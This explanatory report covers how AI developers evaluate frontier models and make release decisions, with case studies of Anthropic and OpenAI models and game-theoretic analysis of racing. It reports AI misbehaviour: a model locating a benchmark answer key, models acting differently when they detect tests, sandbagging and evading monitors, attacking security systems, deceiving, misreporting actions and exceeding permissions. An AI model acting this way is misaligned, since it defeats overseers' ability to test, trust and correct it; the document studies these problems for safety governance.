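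Some shortcuts begin when a model works out that it is being tested. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had done this on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark whose questions were oddly specific and had many conditions. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026), the model inferred that the questions came from a benchmark, identified it, and then found and used the answer key.

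In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind each record was. A model's score is roughly the probability that it will rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families.

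This measurement also needed good elicitation. When Li and colleagues gave every model the same questions instead of choosing the best ones for each, the scores fell by as much as 0.08. They consider their results an upper limit on how often models would recognise a test without being asked, if the models answered honestly.

Other researchers look for unprompted signs that a model recognises a test. Li and colleagues, citing Anthropic's published account, report that the share of test answers in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. But models may recognise a test without mentioning it. Using a method for interpreting a model's internal activity, which Vishwarupe and colleagues describe, Anthropic found signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from a standard programming benchmark, 16% of a test of destructive coding, and under 1% of real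 conversations with users who had agreed to the research.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, altered models' written reasoning in tests for covert actions. The models took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they added it. Training against covert actions had reduced them but also made the models more aware of their situation. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that the models may have improved partly because they had become better at noticing tests. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers.

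Test recognition has the most serious consequences for tests of what a model tends to do. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model takes forbidden actions in 5% of test runs, and the developer's limit for real use is 10%. The model appears to pass, but if recognising the test lowers its rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%, which is above the limit. Repeating the test won't help, because every run has the same bias. A tester has to compare the model's behaviour in settings that resemble tests with its behaviour in settings that resemble ordinary use.

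OpenAI says in its report on GPT-6 Astra that the model's recognition of tests limits what they can show about its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess whether a model would behave as intended because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

Whether a model knows it is being tested matters less for tests of capability, at least when the model succeeds. If it completes a dangerous task without cheating, it has the ability. A failure is harder to interpret because the model might be holding back. Better prompts and tools help a model that is trying to succeed, but they may do little if it isn't.

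Alex Mallen, who studies loss of human control over AI at Redwood Research, told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models aren't gaming their tasks for a very long-term goal, which would be the most alarming explanation. METR was also reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had noticed and reported it, reasoning that the same methods would probably have caught more serious problems. But METR could become more concerned if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

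Researchers can sometimes counter the effect of a model recognising a test by adjusting the model's internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved during tests as it did with real users. The researchers knew what to look for because they had created the difference in behaviour themselves, an advantage that ordinary testing lacks. The experiment also required access to the model's internals, which outside testers often don't have.

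### How much growth the margin must cover

A sound result also goes out of date. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. Progress may be slower. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents could reliably complete some half-hour programming tasks in early 2026, up from tasks of under ten minutes a year before. The length grew at least threefold in that year, which implies a doubling about every seven and a half months, or faster.

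| Time between tests | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3 times |

The interval between tests sets the smallest safe margin. Suppose a developer is worried about models that can complete 100-hour tasks. It tests every six months and expects the length of tasks models can complete to double every four months. That length would grow 2.8 times between tests, so the developer has to set the alarm no higher than about 35 hours. If it tests every three months, it can set the alarm at 59 hours. At this pace, Anthropic's change from a three-month to a six-month interval in 2024 would require a margin about 1.7 times as wide.

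These figures assume that each test is exact and that the developer can respond immediately. If new safeguards take two months to build after the alarm, a developer testing every six months has to allow for eight months of growth, which is a factor of four.

Measurement error widens the margin further. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the top of METR's range was 2.2 times the central estimate. To cover an error of that size as well as six months of growth, a developer would need a margin of about six (2.8 × 2.2). For GPT-5.6 Sol, the top of the range was 3.5 times the central estimate even with METR's usual method of scoring, so the margin would have to be about ten. Anthropic's earlier sixfold margin was in effective compute, so it can't be compared directly with these figures.

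The calculation assumes that the dangerous ability grows as fast as the length of software tasks that models can complete. This is plausible for cyberattacks, which consist largely of software work. It is more doubtful for biological weapons, since Hong and colleagues found a wide gap between what models knew and what novices could do with their help. The ability to help novices might grow more slowly than the trend suggests, or it might jump if a new model or a better tool removed the one difficulty that had been stopping most people.

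A developer would do better to estimate a separate trend for each ability it fears, but a trend needs several measurements, and laboratory trials produce them too slowly. Quick tests can supply some of them. A developer that ran quick tests monthly would have to allow for growth of only about 1.2 times between results, as long as the scores still tracked the ability it was worried about. Scores stop tracking the ability once models reach the top of a question set, and the developer then needs a harder set before it can rely on monthly testing.

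## Deciding when a threshold is reached or cannot be ruled out

Tests rarely produce a single result that everybody accepts, so a developer often has to decide about a release with mixed or incomplete evidence, such as a high score on one benchmark, an expert's doubts and an unfinished trial.

A developer can release the model as planned, add stronger safeguards first, limit access to people it has reason to trust, delay the release until it has better evidence or protection, or withhold the model indefinitely. If it hosts the model itself, it can also combine these options, for example by releasing the model to everyone but keeping the riskiest features for approved users. This mostly isn't possible when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them gets the whole model.

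Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's Safety Advisory Group makes two separate findings. The group first decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, hasn't crossed it, or needs a "deep dive", which may mean expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group then assesses the safeguards and can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or recommend stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these demands to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

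### Who has to prove what

When results are unclear, whether a model needs safeguards depends on the burden of proof. The developer can release the model without safeguards if the rule requires them only once someone has shown that the danger is present, but not if the developer has to show that the danger is absent.

In the invented example used earlier, with a possible gain of 20 and a possible loss of 1,000, full safeguards were the better choice once the chance of danger passed about 1%. A developer that waited to add them until the chance reached 50% would be choosing an option worth −490 over one worth 10. When the possible harm is this large and safeguards give up so little of the gain, the developer should have to show that the danger is absent, and be about 99% sure of it.

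Anthropic's policy in early 2025 required the company to show that a model was far enough from the threshold. OpenAI's framework treats doubt about capability differently from doubt about safeguards. Staff judge capability by weighing "the totality of available evidence", and the framework doesn't say what to conclude if that evidence is balanced. But the advisory group must be confident that safeguards are sufficient before it recommends release. If a model may be underperforming on purpose and testers can't overcome the problem, OpenAI tells them to assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model could really do.

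OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms during training also puts the burden of proof on staff, who should pause the work unless they can show that the alarm is false. In the incident of 20 September, the model in training reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours later. If the rule covers this kind of alert, staff took about five times as long as it allows.

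### Two precautions in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The company's policy required stronger protections, known as ASL-3, for any model that could give significant help with biological or chemical weapons to someone with basic technical training. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the model's system card as reporting "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway".

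Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections, which cover universal jailbreaks and theft of the weights, although it hadn't established that the model was over the threshold. Karnofsky (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company did so because it felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and later led the rewrite of its policy, but he writes that his views are his own.

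Anthropic had the protections in place for the launch, but it never settled whether the model needed them. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite considerable effort that included a well-resourced randomised trial. He calls this the "grey zone", where a developer can neither make a good case that a risk is low nor persuade a broad audience that it is high. If Anthropic had waited for proof of danger, it would have offered its best models without the protections for those nine months.

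The precaution was practical because Anthropic had already done much of the work. Karnofsky credits the policy with getting many departments to cooperate on filters against jailbreaks. Researchers had to build the filters, engineers had to run them cheaply on every relevant request, and other staff had to handle complaints and exemptions and work with the partners who offer Claude on their own platforms. He is unsure whether protection against this one kind of misuse deserved so much effort, but doubts the company would have made that effort without something like the policy.

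OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's framework rates a model High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. A model rated High requires strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release. In June 2025, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching this threshold and described how it was preparing. When it launched the agent in July, it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help novices that much, but it treated the agent as High anyway and released it with the corresponding safeguards.

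The framework already required staff to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", without waiting for a formal finding. But it didn't require them to treat an unclear result as High, so OpenAI chose to do that at the time.

Google handled a borderline result differently in the spring of 2025. It reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, released in March, had crossed its early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Newman and colleagues quote Google as saying that a revised version might reach the dangerous level within a few months, and that it had sped up its work on safeguards. An early-warning threshold lets a developer acknowledge a worrying result without having to hold back the current model, but the public can use that model while the developer is still preparing safeguards.

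### Claude Mythos Preview: caution without a threshold

In spring 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, the flaw-finding model that preceded Fable 5. The public did not get a model of this class until Fable 5 launched on 9 June.

None of Anthropic's thresholds required this for a model whose cyber skills made it dangerous. Version 3.0 of its policy had taken effect shortly before, on 24 February. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that the new version no longer mentioned cyber operations. Earlier versions had listed them as a capability Anthropic was assessing, but had never made them a formal category. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal, and suggest that Anthropic may have come to think cyberattacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

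So Anthropic was stricter with Mythos Preview than its thresholds required. Releasing the model to everyone would not have broken any commitment about cyber capabilities, and nobody outside the company could have predicted from the policy that it would limit the release.

### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI did have a cyber threshold when it built Astra. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that use them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. The framework then calls for the halt described earlier, which lasts until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard for safeguards and security.

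| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It can't rule out that Astra is Critical | Paused Astra work that didn't meet new security controls; monitored all of Astra's work as an agent |
| 18 August | Preliminary evidence that Astra may be Critical | Kept many Astra tasks paused; let others continue under the new controls |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Judged the safeguards good enough for release |
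| 3 September | No change | Began the release, with the most advanced cyber features limited to a small group of testers |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after a few days of tests, staff concluded on the night of 6 August that they couldn't rule out the Critical level. The company announced this the next day.

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating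 system. It found a way to run commands on a computer whose browser had only opened a file, and a way for an ordinary user to take full control of the operating system.

These results are striking, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's detailed examples involve only a few. OpenAI therefore had to use judgement to reach a finding of Critical, and it leaned towards the finding that placed more requirements on the company.

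It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its framework. One passage requires the halt once a model reaches the Critical threshold. Another covers models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" that level, and requires additional safeguards during development without mentioning a halt. OpenAI's actions in August fit the second passage well, but whether they complied with the first depends on which date counts.

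The framework doesn't specify what to do while a finding is uncertain, so the threshold can reasonably be counted as reached on either of two dates. The first is 1 September, when OpenAI declared it reached. By then the new safeguards were in place and there was nothing left to halt. The second is 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule it out. On that reading, development should have stopped until the company had specified a Critical standard, but some Astra training continued, provided it met the new controls. Those controls could be considered the standard, although OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had spent the past weeks defining stronger security requirements and had only started to put them in place.

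Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. More than a year earlier, after the 2025 revision, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted that the company hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI settled that response while it had a valuable model waiting for release, a situation that rules written in advance are supposed to prevent.

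OpenAI attributes its two-week pause in training that August to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, so the pause was not the halt described in the framework.

For release, the framework required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitoring would have to stop the other 8.5%. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

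However, one of the safeguards supporting the release had become weaker. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write out while working. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra has more control over this text than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI replied that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. That may be enough, but outsiders can't check because "sufficiently" is too loosely defined.

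The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, later reported results that seem to conflict with OpenAI's account. According to Mint, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in the institute's simulations. These attacks reach their targets through software that the targets depend on. OpenAI and the institute tested Astra in different situations, so both sets of results could be right.

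Astra's uses have also grown since the launch. On 29 September, OpenAI added a section to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Under the framework, a significant change in how people use an existing model can warrant a new assessment, because safeguards that suit a chatbot may not suit an agent that runs continuously. On 5 November, OpenAI announced another product, GPT-6 Cyber, which its *Safety* news page describes as an advance in "aligned cybersecurity agents".

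### GPT-6.1 Astra: a decision about tendencies

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and, in some tests, didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permissions without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users about its work.

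The problem may have been linked to the new model's greater persistence on difficult tasks. Persistence generally makes an agent more useful, but not when it is trying to get past a rule. Mint reports that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions.

The decision doesn't fit easily with a framework built on capability thresholds, because OpenAI was objecting to what the model tended to do. No threshold in the framework covers deception or exceeding permission. The framework does treat good behaviour as a possible safeguard, however. It lists several arguments that a developer could use to show that a capable model won't cause severe harm by itself:

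- The model can't carry out the harmful task alone.
- It reliably follows human values, or its instructions.
- Human and automated oversight would catch it.
- The system it runs in gives it no way to do the damage.

If a model can't break into anything important, its developer may not need to show that it is well behaved. If it can, the developer needs at least one of the other arguments, and evidence of deception weakens the second and third. On this reading, capability tests determine how trustworthy a model has to be, and tests of its tendencies show whether it is trustworthy enough.

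But this doesn't fully explain the decision. The framework is about catastrophic harm, and the reported faults were much milder. It also gave misalignment a limited role. As *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted, cybersecurity was the only category in which a threshold triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, also covers loss of control, but neither framework gives a figure for the "bar" that Jain mentioned. Outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short of that bar, or whether OpenAI chose it before or after seeing the results.

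A developer could set such a limit in advance, for example by deciding not to release any model that misreports its actions in more than one task in 1,000. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 tasks would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so seeing none would be fairly good evidence that the rate was lower. Testing on this scale is feasible, since OpenAI had already compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks.

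Models can recognise tests and may behave better in them, so a good result is weak evidence of good behaviour. A bad result is stronger evidence of a problem, because the model misbehaved even though it may have recognised the test. OpenAI therefore had firmer grounds for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra than a developer has for releasing a model that passes the same tests.

OpenAI has since asked for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. According to IT之家, it accepts that this will slow its releases.

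### What the rules settled

In all five cases, people made judgements that no rule had made for them, but the rules did more in some than in others.

| Model | What an earlier rule settled | What the developer judged at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 protections, unless Anthropic could show that the model was far enough from the threshold | Whether its case for low risk was still good enough |
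| ChatGPT agent | Safeguards and security required at High | Whether to treat unclear evidence as High |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Nothing about cyber capabilities | Whether to limit access, and to whom |
| GPT-6 Astra | Stronger safeguards during development and before release | What a Critical standard was, which work to pause and who would get the strongest features |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Sufficient safeguards, with good behaviour as one possible kind | How much deception and overstepping was too much |

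Anthropic's rule did the most to determine an outcome because it required the protections once the company was no longer confident in its argument that risk was low. OpenAI's rules specified the kind of response, but not how much doubt would trigger it or how much protection would be enough.

All five judgements were also cautious, at least about whether the model needed special treatment. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that developers usually judge this way. They have good reason to publicise a decision to be careful, and may announce nothing when they decide that an unclear result doesn't matter.

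### When declaring a threshold crossed is expensive

A developer that declares a threshold crossed has to do what its rule requires. The more burdensome those requirements are, the more reason the developer has to find that its model is still below the threshold.

Karnofsky describes this pressure at Anthropic. The company's old policy had higher thresholds, for more advanced help with weapons and for dramatic acceleration of AI research, and its leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years. Staff generally understood that crossing them would require Anthropic to protect the weights against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something with a similar effect. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he thought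 the public would gain little from it. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities" and to declare safeguards on track, but he doesn't believe this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

Karnofsky's solution was to separate the description of a risk from what the company must do about it. Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes risk reports that say how large it thinks the risks are, and a roadmap of safety goals that it considers ambitious but achievable. He expects staff to be more honest in the reports because an unwelcome conclusion no longer forces the company to stop. The experience with ASL-3 partly supports him, because those protections were feasible and Anthropic applied them without proof that they were needed.

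Newman and colleagues would change who makes the decision. They wrote eight months before version 3.0, so they weren't answering Karnofsky, but their argument applies to his account. They point out that food and medicine regulators don't let manufacturers be the only judges of whether their products are safe, because manufacturers have an interest in selling them. If pressure distorts a company's findings, that is a reason to give the decision to someone who isn't under that pressure, and the rule can stay as strict as before.

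Williams and Freund take a position between these two. They accept that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring its higher thresholds crossed, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. But they warn that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports, which amounts to "grading its own homework". They also expect a report that finds an unacceptable risk and justifies going ahead to draw less public reaction than a pause would.

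We can compare the two solutions using the same invented numbers. Suppose the developer bears only a tenth of the harm from a dangerous release, and so counts a loss of 100 instead of 1,000. The table shows how likely the danger has to be before declaring the threshold crossed becomes the better choice. In the first row, a declaration leads to safeguards, which leave a value of 10. In the second, it leads to a pause, which means a loss of 50.

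| Response that the rule requires | Developer that bears a tenth of the harm | Judge who counts all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards (+10) | 8% | 1% |
| Pause (−50) | 58% | 7% |

If the rule requires a pause, this developer does best by staying silent until the probability of danger reaches 58%. Under Karnofsky's solution, which requires only safeguards, that figure falls to 8%. If an outside judge makes the decision instead, the figure is 7% when the rule requires a pause and 1% when it requires only safeguards. A less burdensome response therefore reduces the developer's bias but doesn't remove it.

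But the example favors the outside judge by assuming that the judge has all the evidence, counts all the harm and can make the company comply. Karnofsky expects a company that never cared much about the risk to abandon its promise to pause once keeping it becomes expensive, and an outside finding has no force if the company can rewrite the rule. Anthropic's long effort to assess the biological risk didn't settle the question, and an independent judge with the same evidence would still have needed a rule for whether to treat the threshold as reached.

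Karnofsky partly agrees with his critics. He is enthusiastic about moving towards outside review, and he calls the statement "We can’t leave this up to the companies" mostly true. He disagrees with them about what a company should promise until someone else can judge.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that all developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each new capability threshold, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму* (2026). They would first have to show that people can monitor a model's behaviour well enough. This could be hard to show, since OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

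## Keeping the rule when competitors press ahead

OpenAI wanted its November proposal to cover every developer, because a developer that waits alone may lose customers, staff and investors to those that don't wait. Fear of these losses can affect how long a company tests a model, when it releases the model and whether it keeps its rule.

### Less time for testing

Suppose a company has set aside eight weeks to test a model, and in the second week a rival announces a launch for the following month. Managers now want to launch by then too. They can drop the slow tests, such as trials with volunteers, and keep the question sets that take a few days. The model still comes out with a test report, but the report lacks the evidence that takes longest to gather.

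In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut its safety testing, and that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess new models. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and quotes a current tester who thought OpenAI should be growing more cautious.

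The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says the newspaper's sources suggested that the motive was to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. It also describes two specific complaints. One was that OpenAI had promised to give models extra training to see whether someone could make them more dangerous, for example in biology, but had done this only with older, weaker models. The other was that testers sometimes worked on a checkpoint, an intermediate version of the model, instead of the version the public would get.

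OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems at the time, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and that it followed best practice on extra training, for which no standard existed.

OpenAI's system card for o3, one of the models in the newspaper's report, made some of this easier to check. METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3 and a smaller model over 15 days, but OpenAI also gave outside testers the versions it intended to launch. It had run automated tests throughout training and repeated them on those versions. It had also trained a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests. This partly answers the complaint about extra training, although removing refusals reveals only the knowledge a model already has,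 not what it could do after someone trained it further on biology.

Testing periods were also short for models other than o3. METR received a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before its release in February 2025, and SecureBio had a week to test GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Outside testers' access has improved in other ways. For its work on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR had the final version, another version without the usual safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

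A shorter test can be as good as a longer one. Software can now run tests in two weeks that might once have taken people months, and a small update may need less testing than a new generation of models. But automation does little to speed up a trial in which volunteers have to grow cells, and such slow tests were becoming more important by 2025 because models were beginning to outscore experts on written questions. The claim that competition led to shorter tests rests on unnamed sources, but it is compatible with OpenAI's explanation, since a company in a hurry has more reason to automate.

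### A game between two developers

A game with invented numbers shows why competition can shorten testing even if nobody wants it to. Two developers each choose whether to test a model fully or release it early. The numbers are the first developer's gains and exclude any harm to the public.

| | Rival tests fully | Rival ships early |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests fully | 3 | 1 |
| Developer ships early | 4 | 2 |

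Shipping early gets the developer 1 more than testing does, whatever the rival does (4 instead of 3 if the rival tests, 2 instead of 1 if the rival ships early). The rival faces the same choice, so both ship early and get 2, although both would have got 3 if they had both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result can change if each developer promises to keep testing as long as the other does, and to answer an early launch with one of its own. Suppose a developer detects an early launch with probability *d*, soon enough to cancel the rival's advantage. A rival that launches early then gets 2 with probability *d* and 4 otherwise, an average of 4 − 2*d*. Testing is worth 3, so it is the better choice when *d* is above one half.

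The response has to come quickly. If the early shipper has already secured a share *f* of its advantage by then, shipping is worth 4 − 2*d*(1 − *f*), where *d* is the probability of detection. When *f* is a quarter, testing is the better choice only if *d* exceeds two-thirds. When *f* is a half, testing isn't better even if detection is certain.

False alarms can also start a race, because a developer that wrongly suspects its rival may stop testing first. If this happens with probability *a* and leaves each with a payoff of 2, testing is worth only 3 − *a*, and the detection rate *d* has to exceed (1 + *a*)/2. A false alarm rate of 20% therefore raises the required detection rate from 50% to 60%.

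Rivals can see when a developer releases a model, but they usually can't see whether it planned eight weeks of tests and did only one. The public learned about OpenAI's shorter tests only after eight people talked to a newspaper.

The promise also works only on a rival that would rather see both companies test than both race. Karnofsky doubts that this describes the industry. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a leader's pause as an opportunity. If such a company gets 3 when both race, because it hopes to overtake the leader, and only 2 when both test, then threatening to race won't make it test.

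Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in more detail in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team values winning safely at 1 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is called enmity.

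When *e* is 1, teams see no value in each other's success. If two such teams have capabilities that fall at random between 0 and 1, and know neither their own capability nor the other's, each does best by choosing a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With *n* teams, the safety level falls to 1/*n*, so the chance of disaster with five teams is 80%.

If both teams can see both capabilities, the one behind gives up all its safety to try to catch up, and the leader can keep its safety level only as high as its lead. The average gap between two random capabilities is a third, so the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. Less enmity lets the leader keep more safety for the same lead. If *e* is one half, it can keep twice as much, up to the maximum of 1.

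In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the teams learn who is ahead and make a single choice, and this information makes the race more dangerous. In the two-developer game, a developer learns whether its rival is cutting its tests and can respond, so better detection makes testing more attractive. A developer that lets rivals check its testing might therefore help to slow a race, while one that advertises its lead might speed it up.

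### Clauses about competitors

Several developers have rules that depend partly on what their rivals do. In his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky suggested an "escape clause" that would let a company stop following its commitments if someone who wasn't following them was close to building more capable models. METR had proposed a similar clause in 2023. A company using it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its work was no longer safe.

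OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a narrower clause, which applies when a rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability, but only after rigorously confirming what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival.

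Anthropic's current clauses mostly commit the company to do more, rather than less, in certain situations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists three of these clauses in an appendix. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

| Clause | Situation | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
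| Karnofsky, 2024 | Someone outside the commitments is close to building more capable models | May stop following the commitments |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, under the conditions above |
| Anthropic, in the lead | Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it does or loses its lead |
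| Anthropic, careful rivals | Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that argument | Must match or exceed the rivals' protection, and delay until it does |
| Anthropic, better protection elsewhere | Strong evidence that a rival has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Must make a significant effort to match it, but needn't delay |

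OpenAI's conditions would stop it from weakening its safeguards without saying so publicly, but they could still let the least careful developer lead others to weaken theirs. If attackers can already get dangerous help from a rival's poorly protected model, weakening OpenAI's safeguards adds little to the overall risk. The condition about overall risk is therefore easiest to meet when the rival's safeguards are worst. Two companies could each reason this way about the other, and both end up with weak safeguards.

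Anthropic's promise for when it is in the lead resembles the leader's choice in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, since the company uses its lead to work on safety and stops doing so when the lead is gone. The promise about careful rivals is harder to trigger. With four relevant rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of providing strong evidence, the chance that all four would do so is only 41%.

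The two promises don't cover the situation that worries people most, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case, though it says it would strongly consider it. It also expects that it will often have to use its judgement because it lacks the information to tell whether a given situation applies.

This changes the burden of proof. A company that isn't sure about its rivals keeps to its own rule under Karnofsky's clause or OpenAI's, but has no duty to delay under Anthropic's. Suppose two developers would each be willing to test if the other did, but neither can see what the other is doing. If both start by testing, both continue, but if each waits for strong evidence about the other, both ship early even though their intentions are the same.

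### How Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy was closer to the other two. Anthropic described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if it didn't have those measures.

Williams and Freund trace the history of an exception in a footnote to Anthropic's policy. In 2023, it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor pressing ahead so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic might lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

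On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. The new policy kept the existing ASL-3 protections in the first group and moved stronger security, able to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model's weights, to the second. It dropped the implied promise to pause, leaving only the clauses about competitors.

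Anthropic justified this as a response to a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on what all developers do, so one company can't make the world safe by itself. If one company pauses to build protections while others go on without them, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The company that paused loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public, and the world could end up less safe than if the company had continued. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

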